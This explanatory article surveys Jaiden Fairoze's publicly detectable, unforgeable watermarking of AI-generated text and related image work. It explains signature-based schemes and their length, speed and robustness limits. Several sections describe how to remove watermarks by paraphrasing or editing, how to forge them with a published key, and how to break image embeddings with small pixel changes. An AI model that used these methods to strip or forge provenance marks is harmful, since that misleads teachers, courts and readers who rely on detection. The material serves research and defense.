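# Jaiden Fairoze on cryptographic watermarking of AI-generated text and watermark policy

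## Who is Jaiden Fairoze, and what problem does his watermarking work address?

Jaiden Fairoze is a cryptographer who works on how to prove where AI-generated text and images came from. A watermark is a hidden signal added to content as a model generates it, so that software can later recognise the content. With five co-authors, Fairoze designed a watermark for AI-generated text that anyone can check but only the model's provider can make.

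Fairoze did his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by the cryptographer Sanjam Garg. He and his colleagues introduced their text watermark in an October 2023 preprint and revised the paper in January 2025 (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*). He worked on images as an intern at Google DeepMind, and *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) examines why a watermark that anyone can check is hard to make durable. He also co-wrote *SoK* (2024), short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content. In 2024–25 he was one of six graduate fellows of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Security, Privacy,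 and Provenance for Generative AI* (14 May 2026), he calls the text scheme "the first publicly-detectable and unforgeable watermarking scheme for language models". The rest of the dissertation covers weaknesses in the guardrails around language models and models that leak secrets from their context.

### How a secret-key watermark works

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically has 50,000 or more. At each step, the neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The provider's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

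Much of this randomness is harmless. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which a model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and few readers would care which. The choice normally depends on a random number. A secret-key watermark replaces that number with one that looks random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute later. One such choice isn't enough to show that a text is watermarked, but a few hundred together can be strong evidence.

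The easiest version to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the secret key and the token or tokens just before it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest setting, each list holds half the vocabulary. The split looks arbitrary, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same split. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

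The bonus has the most effect when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. The setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in much of their testing multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" start at 50% each and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. If a red token starts at 99% and the remaining 1% is green, the red token is still chosen 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly doesn't change words that have to be right, but this also makes it hard to embed in a passage where nearly every word has to be right, such as a memorised quotation.

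Checking the text requires neither the model nor the prompt. Software with the key rebuilds the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will choose green tokens about half the time, so a text of T tokens has an expected green count of T/2, with a variance of T/4. For 200 tokens, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A count of 140 is about 5.7 standard deviations above that average. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a hundred million texts.

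Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when its count of green tokens is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which for 200 tokens means about 128 green ones. They generated about 500 passages of that length with a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them reached the threshold. Those that fell short were mostly predictable text, including near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised. The false-alarm rate at this threshold is low, about 3 in 100,000, but a university that checked a million honest essays would expect to flag around 30 of them. The calculation also treats token colours as independent coin tosses. This assumption fails when a text keeps repeating a phrase, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. Counting each repeated phrase once fixes the problem.

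A green list tilts the model's probabilities, but later designs avoid this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised one of them, the Gumbel scheme, at OpenAI in 2022 and outlined it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The key yields a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. On average over all keys, this rule chooses each token exactly as often as the model would have. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir then built a watermark that is provably undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell its output from the model's ordinary output without the key.

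Companies have since begun using secret-key watermarks in large products. Google DeepMind built SynthID-Text, which is related to the Gumbel scheme, into its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would include a version of it, as Aaronson recounts in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*.

### The trouble with one key

All of these designs use the same key to make the mark and to check it. Fairoze and colleagues start from the consequences of this, which are tolerable when only the provider wants to check. For everyone else, there are two possibilities, both bad.

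The provider can keep the key and run the check as a service, but anyone who wants a text checked then has to share it with the provider. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote the summary of their medical record and would have to send the summary to an AI company to find out. A lawyer with a client's letter or an editor with an unpublished manuscript would face the same problem. Confidential texts like these may well be the ones most worth checking.

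Relying on the provider to run the check also creates a conflict of interest. Fairoze and colleagues imagine a company in court over an inappropriate text that its model allegedly produced. The natural test is to look for the company's watermark, but only the company can do this. A court could perhaps reduce the problem by ordering the company to give its key to a neutral expert. A teacher, journalist or small publisher has no such power and must trust the company's answer.

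Without the key, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model watermarks its text. Anthropic has stated that its model Claude Fable 5.1 carries a watermark, and Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm this using only prompts and the model's replies. A published test for green-list watermarks worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had marked locally, but it detected nothing on Claude in any of ten initial configurations. A redesigned test detected a shift in word choice that two sibling models lacked. The verdict under the audit's own rules was still "inconclusive", because the model had refused many of the requests and the refusals clustered in a way those rules did not allow. When Anthropic later extended the watermark to the siblings, one of them showed a shift of the same size. This makes a real watermark probable, but the key holder could have answered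 the question at once. The audit also addressed only whether the model marks its text at all, which is easier to determine than whether a particular paragraph carries the mark.

Providers could open their checking services to everyone, but they have been slow to do so. Google requires people to apply for access to its text detector. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson complains that Google has been "stingy" in granting access, so the detector is of little use to colleagues who want to know whether students are cheating. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to some business customers and to eligible bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers, educational organisations and independent researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company plans to widen access over time. Wider access would help the teacher, but both objections above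 would remain, because the provider would still receive the text and supply the answer.

The company could instead publish the key. Anyone could then check text privately, without trusting the company, but anyone could also forge the watermark. A forger with the green-list key could compute which words are green at each position and choose a green one wherever several words would fit. A person could do this by hand, and another language model could do it in seconds. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tested such attacks on current secret-key watermarks and found that a fully transparent detector directly enables forgery.

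Fairoze and colleagues name two uses of a watermark that depend on nobody but the provider being able to make it. A provider may want to vouch for a text, so that readers know it came from a credible source, or to disown a defamatory paragraph by pointing out that it lacks the watermark. Once the key is public, the mark no longer shows that a text came from the provider, and an enemy of the provider can forge it on the defamatory paragraph. An attacker could also flood the internet with marked text that no AI wrote, until nobody had reason to believe the detector.

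### Hashes, signatures and public keys

Cryptographers long ago addressed the same problem for ordinary documents by replacing the single key with a pair of keys. Their approach uses hash functions and digital signatures.

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a word or a whole book, into a short string of bits of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different one. Some inputs must share a hash, but with a good hash function nobody can find two that do. In practice, the hash therefore works as a fingerprint that belongs to only one document.

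A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone can verify. A signature scheme has three procedures. The first generates a secret key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which the signer can publish. The second uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message, usually from its hash. The third takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns true if the signature is valid and false if it isn't. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital signature depends on the message, so one copied from another document will fail verification.

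This is useful because of a property called unforgeability. Fairoze and colleagues use the standard definition, in which the attacker knows the public key and can ask the signer to sign as many messages of its choice as it likes. The attacker wins if it can then produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. A scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. In practice, designers pick a security level in bits. At 128 bits, a common choice, the best attack should need about 2^128 steps, a number with 39 digits.

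Applying this split to watermarks removes most of the dilemma. A provider makes a publicly detectable watermark with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a public key. The patient can check the summary on a home computer without sending it to anyone, and the court can run the check without asking the defendant. Publishing the public key does not enable a forger to sign text. False alarms also practically disappear, because a valid signature is far less likely to occur by chance than 128 green tokens.

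Some conflict of interest remains. Anyone can now check that a mark is present, and a company will find it hard to explain away a valid signature under its own key. A missing mark is weaker evidence, because a provider could have turned the watermark off to generate text it wanted to be able to deny. Fairoze and colleagues assume that an honest provider runs the watermarking procedure whenever its model writes, but a public key doesn't let outsiders enforce this.

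C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, attaches a signed record to a photograph's file as metadata, and anyone can verify it. Plain text has nowhere to attach such a record, and someone who copies a paragraph out of a chat window takes only the words, so the signature has to be in the words themselves to stay with the paragraph. Fairoze and his co-authors embed it there by using the same freedom to choose tokens that the green list relies on.

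## How does the scheme hide a checkable signature in text, and at what cost?

In Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the model writes a short opening passage, the provider's software signs it, and the wording of the rest of the text carries the signature. The software uses a hash function to convert any passage to a single bit, 0 or 1. The provider can't choose a passage's hash, but it can have the model write a different passage.

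### Writing the text

The provider creates a secret signing key and a matching public key. It also picks a random string, r, which goes into every hash and which it publishes with the public key. It then fixes a block length of ℓ tokens and generates text in five steps:

1. The model writes an opening block, t, in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the opening block with a function H1 and signs the hash.
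3. It adds redundant bits to the signature with an error-correcting code. The result is called a codeword.
4. It hashes the opening block again with a different function, H2, and uses the output as a mask: wherever the mask has a 1, it flips the corresponding bit of the codeword.
5. The model writes another block, and the software hashes it with a third function, H3. If the result matches the next bit of the masked codeword, the software keeps the block. If not, it discards the block and the model tries again from the same point. This continues until the text carries every bit.

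The masked codeword is c = H2(r ‖ t) ⊕ Encode(Sign(H1(r ‖ t))), where ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ flips bits as in step 4. Step 5 uses rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates until one meets a condition and keeping that one.

The mask protects the quality of the text. In the October 2023 version of the paper, Fairoze and colleagues required a signature scheme whose signatures look like random bits, such as the Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) scheme. A codeword doesn't look random, because its redundant bits depend on the others, so embedding it directly would bias the model's choices. Masking makes the bits look random again.

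A toy example uses a three-bit signature, one bit per block and no error correction. Suppose the model opens with "The harbour was quiet that morning." The signature is 101 and the mask is 011, so the masked signature is 110 and the next three blocks must hash to 1, 1 and 0. For the first block, the model writes "A few gulls", which hashes to 0, so the software discards it. The next attempt, "Two fishing boats", hashes to 1, so the software keeps it. The first attempt at the second block, "rocked at anchor", also hashes to 1, so the software keeps that too. For the third block, the software discards "while the tide", which hashes to 1, and keeps "and fog hid the pier", which hashes to 0. The reader sees ordinary text: "The harbour was quiet that morning. Two fishing boats rocked at anchor and fog hid the pier."

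The detector hashes the opening block with H2 to recover the mask, 011, and hashes the three later blocks to recover 110. It removes the mask to get 101, then uses the public key to test whether 101 is a valid signature on the H1 hash of the opening block. If the detector doesn't know where the opening block begins, it tries every position. A guess would match a three-bit signature one time in eight, but signatures in the real scheme have 328 bits.

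### When the next word is certain

The method depends on the model having more than one plausible way to continue the text. In an example Fairoze and colleagues take from earlier work on hidden messages, a model will almost certainly follow "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus" with "Rex". If a block consists of that one token and it hashes to the wrong bit, the software discards it, the model writes "Rex" again, and generation stalls.

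Error correction lets the software accept a wrong bit and continue. The simplest code repeats every bit three times, so that 101 becomes 111000111, and the detector takes a majority vote within each group of three, so one wrong bit in a group doesn't change the result. Fairoze and colleagues use a more efficient code, which lengthens the signature from 328 bits to 360 and tolerates two bad blocks. After a set number of failed draws, the software keeps the candidate whose hash came closest and counts one error. After two errors, it must redraw until it finds a match, so a third "Rex" could still stall it.

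They tested this allowance on OPT-2.7B, a small open model, using ten prompts with five completions each. Without it, some generations took far longer than others because the software got stuck redrawing. The allowance clearly reduced both the average time and the spread on the five prompts where times had varied most.

### The four guarantees

Fairoze and colleagues prove four properties for the case of one bit per block. For an n-bit codeword, the opening block and the blocks that carry the codeword together take up G = ℓ + ℓn tokens. The proofs treat the hash functions as perfectly random functions, a standard idealisation in cryptography. Below, "negligible" has the same meaning as for signatures, and pk is the public key.

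Completeness means that the detector almost never misses watermarked text. For any watermarked text t of at least G tokens, Pr[Detect(pk, t) = false] is negligible. Each draw has about an even chance of matching the next bit, so the chance of no match after k draws is about 2^−k. The error-correcting code corrects a few such failures.

Soundness, which the paper also calls unforgeability, means that an attacker with the public key and any number of requested watermarked texts t₁, t₂, … has only a negligible probability of forging a new one. A forgery is a text t′ that shares no stretch of ℓ tokens with any of those texts and for which Detect(pk, t′) = true. The proof is by contradiction. If an attacker could produce such a text, anyone could run the detector on it and extract a valid signature on a block that the provider never signed, which would break the signature scheme.

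The watermark is robust in the narrow sense that the detector has a negligible probability of missing it if an editor leaves at least 2G consecutive tokens unchanged, whatever happens to the rest. A long text repeats the pattern of opening block and signature, so any stretch of 2G tokens contains a complete copy.

Distortion-freeness means that no efficient test D can tell watermarked output from ordinary output without the public key. Formally, |Pr[D(ordinary) = 1] − Pr[D(watermarked) = 1]| ≤ ε, where ε shrinks exponentially as the model's output becomes less predictable. If exactly half of the next block's probability lies on blocks that hash to 1, then tossing a fair coin for the bit and drawing a block that matches it gives every block the same probability as drawing it directly. The masked bits look like fair coin tosses, so distortion-freeness follows if the hash function splits the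 probability almost evenly.

A hash function usually splits the possible blocks almost evenly by probability when there are many of them and none is very likely. A block has α bits of min-entropy if its most likely version has probability 2^−α. With 20 bits, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random variables, puts the split within about 0.2 percentage points of even for all but roughly one hash function in 11,000. (The paper gives a smaller failure probability, 2·2^−α, where the inequality gives 2e^(−α/2). Both shrink exponentially, so the theorem still holds.) With only 4 bits, the same formula allows a split as uneven as 75 to 25, so the guarantee is of little use.

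Completeness and distortion-freeness therefore depend on the explicit assumption that every block of ℓ tokens has at least α bits of min-entropy, whatever the prompt. The assumption fails for real models whenever a user asks for the alphabet or an exact copy of a paragraph. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that the proofs of undetectability and efficiency need this assumption, unlike those for the secret-key scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir.

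That scheme keeps a running total of the text's unpredictability and waits until it is high enough. A token that the model gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits, so a "Rex" at 99% adds about 0.01 bits and a word at one in eight adds 3. In an appendix, Fairoze and colleagues explain that they could do this for the opening block, but this would make the detector slower. They could not do it for the blocks that carry the signature, because a detector that didn't know where each block ended would have to try exponentially many combinations.

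### What a successful check proves

The signature in this scheme covers only the opening block. In the toy example, a successful check proves that the provider signed "The harbour was quiet that morning." The check uses the later blocks only for the bits they hash to, so the signature doesn't authenticate the text about the boats or the fog.

Fairoze and colleagues write that any attempted forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion" of tokens from genuine watermarked text, but their theorem requires only one shared stretch of length ℓ. With 16-character blocks and two bits per block, the opening block is one of 165, or about 0.6% of the text.

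At that block length, even the theorem's condition is weak. The common phrase "at the end of the" has 17 characters, so two unrelated texts could easily share a long enough stretch by accident. The proof supports a somewhat sharper claim, that a block whose signature verifies must be one the provider signed. This protects against an attacker who has no signed text to start from, but it falls far short of proving that the provider's model wrote the whole text.

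In the simplest version of the scheme, someone could replace later text and the signature would still verify, as Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix. To counter this, their main algorithm makes the hash of each block depend on all the signature-carrying blocks before it. They say this makes such replacement more difficult, but they don't prove a stronger soundness theorem for it. Another variant saves space in long texts by using the last block that carries one signature as the opening block for the next, though each signature still covers one block.

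They also say the construction can be adapted to any overlap length. The obvious way is to sign a longer opening passage, perhaps several paragraphs. A successful check would then prove more, but changing a single character anywhere in that passage would invalidate the signature.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, find the same gap in the general approach of signing one block and embedding the signature in the next. A successful check certifies the signed block but not the block carrying the signature. In their construction, each block carries a signature on the block before it, so a check over ten blocks covers the first nine. They also replace the ordinary signature with one that still verifies if the signed text has changed slightly, so a successful check certifies that the nine blocks are close to consecutive blocks the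 model produced. The drawback is that each block has to be long enough to hold a whole signature.

The original scheme's published detector returns only true or false, although it finds the position where the signature verifies. Software built on it could highlight the signed words, which a court or newspaper would probably want. A valid signature identifies the holder of a key, who need not be the company that runs the model. Fairoze and colleagues note that an outside firm could embed its own watermark in text from another company's model if the model's interface lists the most likely next tokens.

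### Length and speed

Each short block of text carries only one or two bits, so a digital signature needs a long text. At two bits per block, a 328-bit signature needs 164 blocks. At 16 characters per block, plus 16 for the opening block, the text must be at least 2,640 characters long, or around 440 English words. A random block matches two given bits one time in four, so the model generates about four candidates for every block it keeps, or roughly 10,500 characters for the 2,624 that carry the signature. Error correction adds 16 blocks, or 256 characters.

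Block length is measured in tokens in the theorems but in characters in the implementation. Software that splits a finished text back into tokens may not recover the ones the model produced, which would change the hashes. Using characters avoids this problem. It also makes the text much shorter than it would be with the same block length in tokens, since 16 tokens are usually several times as long as 16 characters.

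The lengths that Fairoze and colleagues report don't fit this arithmetic well. The table compares them with the lengths calculated for a 328-bit signature, assuming roughly four characters per token.

| Block length and bits per block | Calculated characters | Calculated tokens, roughly | Reported tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 characters, 2 bits | 2,640 | 660 | 1,000 |
| 16 characters, 1 bit | 5,264 | 1,320 | 1,000 |
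| 32 characters, 2 bits | 5,280 | 1,320 | 2,000 |

Halving the number of bits per block should nearly double the length of the text, but the reported length is the same for both 16-character settings. Using 360 bits doesn't explain this, since it raises the calculated lengths by only about a tenth. The reported counts have the 1:1:2 ratio expected if they covered all the text generated, including discarded blocks, but those totals would be about 2,600 and 5,200 tokens. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the scheme needs at least several hundred words.

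Evidence from a green-list test builds up gradually as the text gets longer, but the detector finds no signature at all unless the text is long enough to hold the whole signature. In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues prevented the model from ending its text before the signature was complete. This would hardly be practical for a commercial chatbot when a user wants a two-line answer. Milis and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no cryptographic watermark was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

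Fairoze and colleagues tested whether the scheme harms text quality by comparing it with ordinary generation and with the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. They had Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, continue news-like passages, and used GPT-4 Turbo to score 250 completions per setting from 0 to 100. Mean scores fell between 27 and 40 for every method, including generation without a watermark. The watermark therefore caused no obvious damage, even in the most compact setting. But individual scores varied so widely that a small loss of quality could have gone undetected, and the experiment didn't test the stronger claim that no efficient program can tell watermarked text from ordinary output.

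Generating text with the signature scheme was slower than generating it without a watermark, but about twice as fast as with the scheme of Christ and colleagues. Most of their scheme's running time goes to converting the model's vocabulary into binary choices, a step the signature scheme doesn't need. Neither implementation was optimised, and a provider could speed up the signature scheme by generating several candidate blocks in parallel.

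The difference in detection time was much larger. Checking a signature took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the scheme of Christ and colleagues. But the detector was given the signature's starting position, which a reader with a copied passage wouldn't know. A text of 5,280 characters has 2,641 possible starting points for a 2,640-character pattern, and trying them all at 0.01 seconds each would take about 26 seconds. This search time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while detection time for the scheme of Christ and colleagues grows with the square of the length, so the signature scheme should keep an advantage on long documents.

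## Can a watermark that anyone can check also survive editing?

Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection of their text watermark only if an editor leaves untouched a run of text twice as long as one embedded signature. With 16-character blocks that each carry two bits, that run is 5,280 characters, or about 880 words. Error correction raises it to about 5,790 characters.

Ordinary proofreading may leave no such run. Changing a single character in the opening block invalidates the signature. Each later block's hash also covers the signature-carrying blocks before it, so changing one block alters its hash and every hash after it. Error correction can repair only two bad blocks, so it helps only when the change comes near the end. A proofreader who corrected one typo in every 440 words could therefore erase the watermark without knowing it was there. Fairoze and colleagues concede that an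 attacker who can edit the text freely can easily destroy the watermark, and they recommend the scheme for long texts where robustness isn't a concern.

Editing weakens secret-key watermarks more gradually, because every token adds a little evidence. The 200-token passages in the green-list experiment averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detection threshold was about 128. Replacing one token can change its own colour and that of the next token, whose green list depends on it. If someone replaced every tenth token, the average would fall only to about 148. They would have to replace roughly a quarter of the tokens to bring the average down to the threshold.

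When Milis and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in texts that carried a green-list watermark, the detector missed 8.6% of the texts, but it missed 90.1% when they had another language model rephrase them.

### Why a determined editor wins

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that this weakness is general. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without making the content significantly worse. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions, even when the key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses.

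The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker then keeps making changes and undoes any that lower the quality. The result need not mean the same as the original, since a student hiding the use of AI, for example, needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

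After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original text, so it no longer depends on the key. A usable detector rarely flags text unrelated to its key, since otherwise it would flag human writing. The attacker therefore ends up with a text that the detector probably won't flag and that answers the prompt at least as well as the original.

The first assumption is easy to accept, because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. The second is less certain and fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such an answer also leaves no room for a watermark. They also tested the attack on three secret-key watermarks in text from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. For the green-list scheme, the average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, a level that unmarked text reaches about one time in 20. GPT-4 only slightly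 preferred the original texts to the attacked versions.

Fairoze and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their scheme because it is a weak watermark, as Zhang and colleagues define the term. A weak watermark has to resist only a specified set of changes, and must at least survive copying and pasting. The reply is correct, but only because they don't claim that their watermark resists the kind of editor the theorem covers.

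How much it matters that editing can remove a watermark depends on who would want it gone. A student who has handed in a model's essay has good reason to remove the watermark, but a company that uses one to vouch for a report wants to keep it. Weak watermarks can still help developers keep AI text out of training data, because the people who posted the text usually don't care whether a detector finds it.

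### When a durable mark blames the wrong party

*SoK*, the watermarking survey, explains why robustness can also do harm. It reviews more than 100 papers and sets out common definitions for watermarks in text, images, audio and video. Its 14 authors, who include Fairoze, Christ and Gunn, come from ten universities and companies, and they presented it at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

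Suppose a model writes "The minister refused the bribe" and someone changes "refused" to "accepted". A robust watermark survives the change, so the libel carries the provider's mark. This is a forgery under the strict definition of unforgeability in *SoK*, which requires that an attacker have only a negligible chance of producing any text that passes the check, other than the responses they received from the model. A robust check must accept some edited responses, so no single check can be both robust and strictly unforgeable.

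The proposed remedy is to generate content once but check it in different ways. *SoK* defines three algorithms, each of which can have its own key. Detect tests for a watermark and should tolerate editing. Decode recovers a hidden message, such as the model's version number, if the watermark carries one. Attribute returns true only if the content exactly matches something the model produced. For the altered sentence about the minister, Detect should return true because the text came mostly from a model, which is what a teacher would want to know. Attribute should return false because the model never wrote that sentence, which is what a court would want to know.

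A provider can safely publish the attribution key if the scheme uses digital signatures. The text scheme doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because its signatures cover only the opening blocks, but *SoK* describes the necessary extension as easy. Making public detection survive editing is harder, and the survey lists as an open problem whether an efficient scheme can combine strong robustness with public attribution.

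*SoK* describes Fairoze's scheme as offering "unforgeable public attribution". It avoids the phrase "publicly detectable" because that phrase doesn't specify which keys a provider can publish or which properties still hold once they are published. A provider that wants only good text quality and low error rates can publish the key of an ordinary secret-key watermark without losing either.

The survey also ranks guarantees about quality. The weakest is experimental testing, which can miss the kinds of prompt on which a watermark lowers quality. Next comes low distortion, a proven limit on how far the probabilities of watermarked responses can differ from those of ordinary ones. The distortion is the largest value, over all prompts and hidden messages, of ½ Σₓ |Pr[ordinary = x] − Pr[watermarked = x]|, where x ranges over responses. A stronger guarantee is that the watermark is distortion-free,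 meaning that no efficient test can tell a single watermarked response from an ordinary one. The strongest is undetectability, which means that no efficient test can tell watermarked responses from ordinary ones even after examining any feasible number of them.

In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) show why repeated queries matter, using the example of a model that outputs random strings. The watermark picks one random string as its key and returns it every time, so a single response looks ordinary but a second reveals the watermark. Fairoze and his co-authors call their text scheme distortion-free, but their definition lets the test query the model repeatedly, so the scheme counts as undetectable when its entropy assumption holds.

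### Signing a description of an image

Another way to resolve the conflict is to relax unforgeability, so that content counts as a forgery only if it differs substantially from everything the provider marked. In a 2025 paper on images, Fairoze and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, try to build a public watermark this way. They aim for it to survive accidental damage, such as cropping or recompression, and do not address deliberate removal.

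They begin with a fragile version. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. The software hashes the image without the lowest bit of each value, signs the hash and writes the signature into those lowest bits. No value changes by more than 1, so the picture looks the same, but recompressing the image will usually break the signature.

The robust version replaces the hash with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Images that look alike should get similar embeddings. To mark an image x, the software computes its embedding e, signs e to get a signature σ, and hides both in the image with an existing robust watermark. The detector extracts σ and e and makes two tests:

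- Verify(pk, e, σ) tests whether the provider signed this embedding.
- Compare(e, Embed(x′)) tests whether the image in hand, x′, still resembles the one the embedding describes.

The original embedding has to accompany the image because a signature verifies only on exactly the same bits, and even mild compression would slightly change the embedding.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that the combined scheme works if its components do. The hidden watermark must have room for both the signature and the embedding, and the embedding must tolerate the small changes that hiding them makes to the image. The scheme then survives every transformation that both the embedding and the hidden watermark survive, and its error rate is at most the sum of their error rates plus a negligible amount. A forger would have to forge a signature or find a different-looking image whose embedding is close to the signed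 embedding (a collision).

Collisions currently break the scheme. Fairoze and colleagues tested ten families of image-embedding models on pairs containing either an image and a heavily altered copy or two unrelated images. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random unrelated pair. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Without an attacker, the best DINOv2 model scored 0.990 and the best SSCD model scored 0.986.

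They then assumed an attacker with a copy of the embedding model, which anyone would have if the detector were public. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, which is hard to see. The best SSCD model's score fell to 0.057, meaning it nearly always rated the unrelated pair as more similar than the matching pair. The attack made matching images seem less similar and unrelated ones more similar, so this score combines the effects of removal and forgery. They concluded that an attacker can efficiently break every model they tested.

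The models that performed better without an attacker also resisted the attack somewhat better, and DINOv2 was noticeably more resistant than the others. Fairoze and colleagues call this correlation weak but significant, and they suggest that future models closer to human vision might resist collisions on their own. The evidence for this is thin, because they used one standard attack with 20 steps and expect attacks designed for a particular model to do more damage. In practice, researchers soon found ways to force collisions in NeuralHash, an embedding system for recognising child abuse images, after Apple put the model on users' devices in 2021.

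They also suggest that better embeddings could make removal harder. If an embedding matched human vision perfectly, any image that escaped detection would have to look different from the original. Such an embedding wouldn't stop the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, who accepts a different image of equal quality.

Space is a smaller problem. At 128-bit security, the shortest signature Fairoze and colleagues consider takes 384 bits, while TrustMark, a publicly available image watermark, holds at most 200. The smallest SSCD embedding, 512 numbers at eight bits each, would add 4,096 bits. They expect capacity to grow, and meanwhile the image could carry just a reference to a database that holds the rest. The database operator couldn't forge a mark, but the public would again depend on someone else's server and couldn't check an image while it was offline.

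### Signatures that tolerate changes

Text watermarks have a similar problem but a more promising solution. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) traces the fragility of Fairoze's text scheme to digital signatures themselves. It proposes signatures that would still verify after mild changes, and conjectures that they can be built. Lin and colleagues built such signatures a few months later.

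The construction uses a property-preserving hash function. Given the hashes of two texts, anyone can tell whether the texts differ in at most a fixed share of their bits, and no efficient attacker can find two texts for which the answer is wrong. To sign a block y, the software computes its hash h(y), signs the hash in the ordinary way to get τ, and uses the pair (h(y), τ) as the signature. The verifier checks τ, then compares h(y) with the hash of the block being checked to test whether that block is close to y. The image scheme has the same design, except that it uses an embedding where this construction uses a hash that provably resists collisions.

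The detector can also use the hash h(y) and a slightly altered block to work out the original block. In the example of the minister, it would recover "refused" from a text that now reads "accepted". A durable mark would then no longer attribute the libel to the provider, because anyone who checked the text could see what the model had written.

Lin and colleagues argue that their approach weakens the image paper's pessimistic conclusion, at least in principle. But their hash measures how many bits differ, which is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Hashes that measure the distance between pixel values exist if a recently proposed cryptographic assumption holds, but they may be too inefficient for real images.

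The secret-key version of their text scheme tolerates errors in a fixed share of each block. The public-key version, which hides its signatures with the method of Fairoze and his co-authors, tolerates a share that shrinks towards zero as the security level rises. Both versions handle only substitutions, because one inserted or deleted word shifts everything after it and the later blocks no longer line up with the signed ones. Lin and colleagues believe that signatures tolerating insertions and deletions are within reach.

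Golowich and Moitra had already built a watermark that provably survives insertions, deletions and substitutions in a fixed share of the text. They argue that this is the right standard because an attacker can easily replace 5% of words with synonyms, and an honest editor may change just as much. Their scheme treats each token as a pointer to a position in a hidden codeword, so deleting some tokens doesn't change where the others point. The scheme requires text that stays unpredictable throughout and a large vocabulary that grows with the security level.

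Fairoze and colleagues describe this scheme as "in the public setting", but its detector uses the secret key, and Lin and colleagues classify it as private. The scheme shows that a watermark can survive realistic editing, but not that the public can check such a watermark.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues studied how much a provider would lose by opening the detector of an ordinary statistical watermark, one without cryptographic guarantees, to the public. They generated answers to 1,000 questions with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and set the detector to raise one false alarm per 1,000 texts. To test forgery, they tried to add the watermark to human-written answers. The table shows how often attacks on a Gumbel watermark with one key succeeded.

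| Attack | No access to a detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A detector that answers only yes or no helps a forger very little. But a downloadable detector would contain the key, so the provider would have to run it as a service, and the patient would still have to send the medical summary to the provider.

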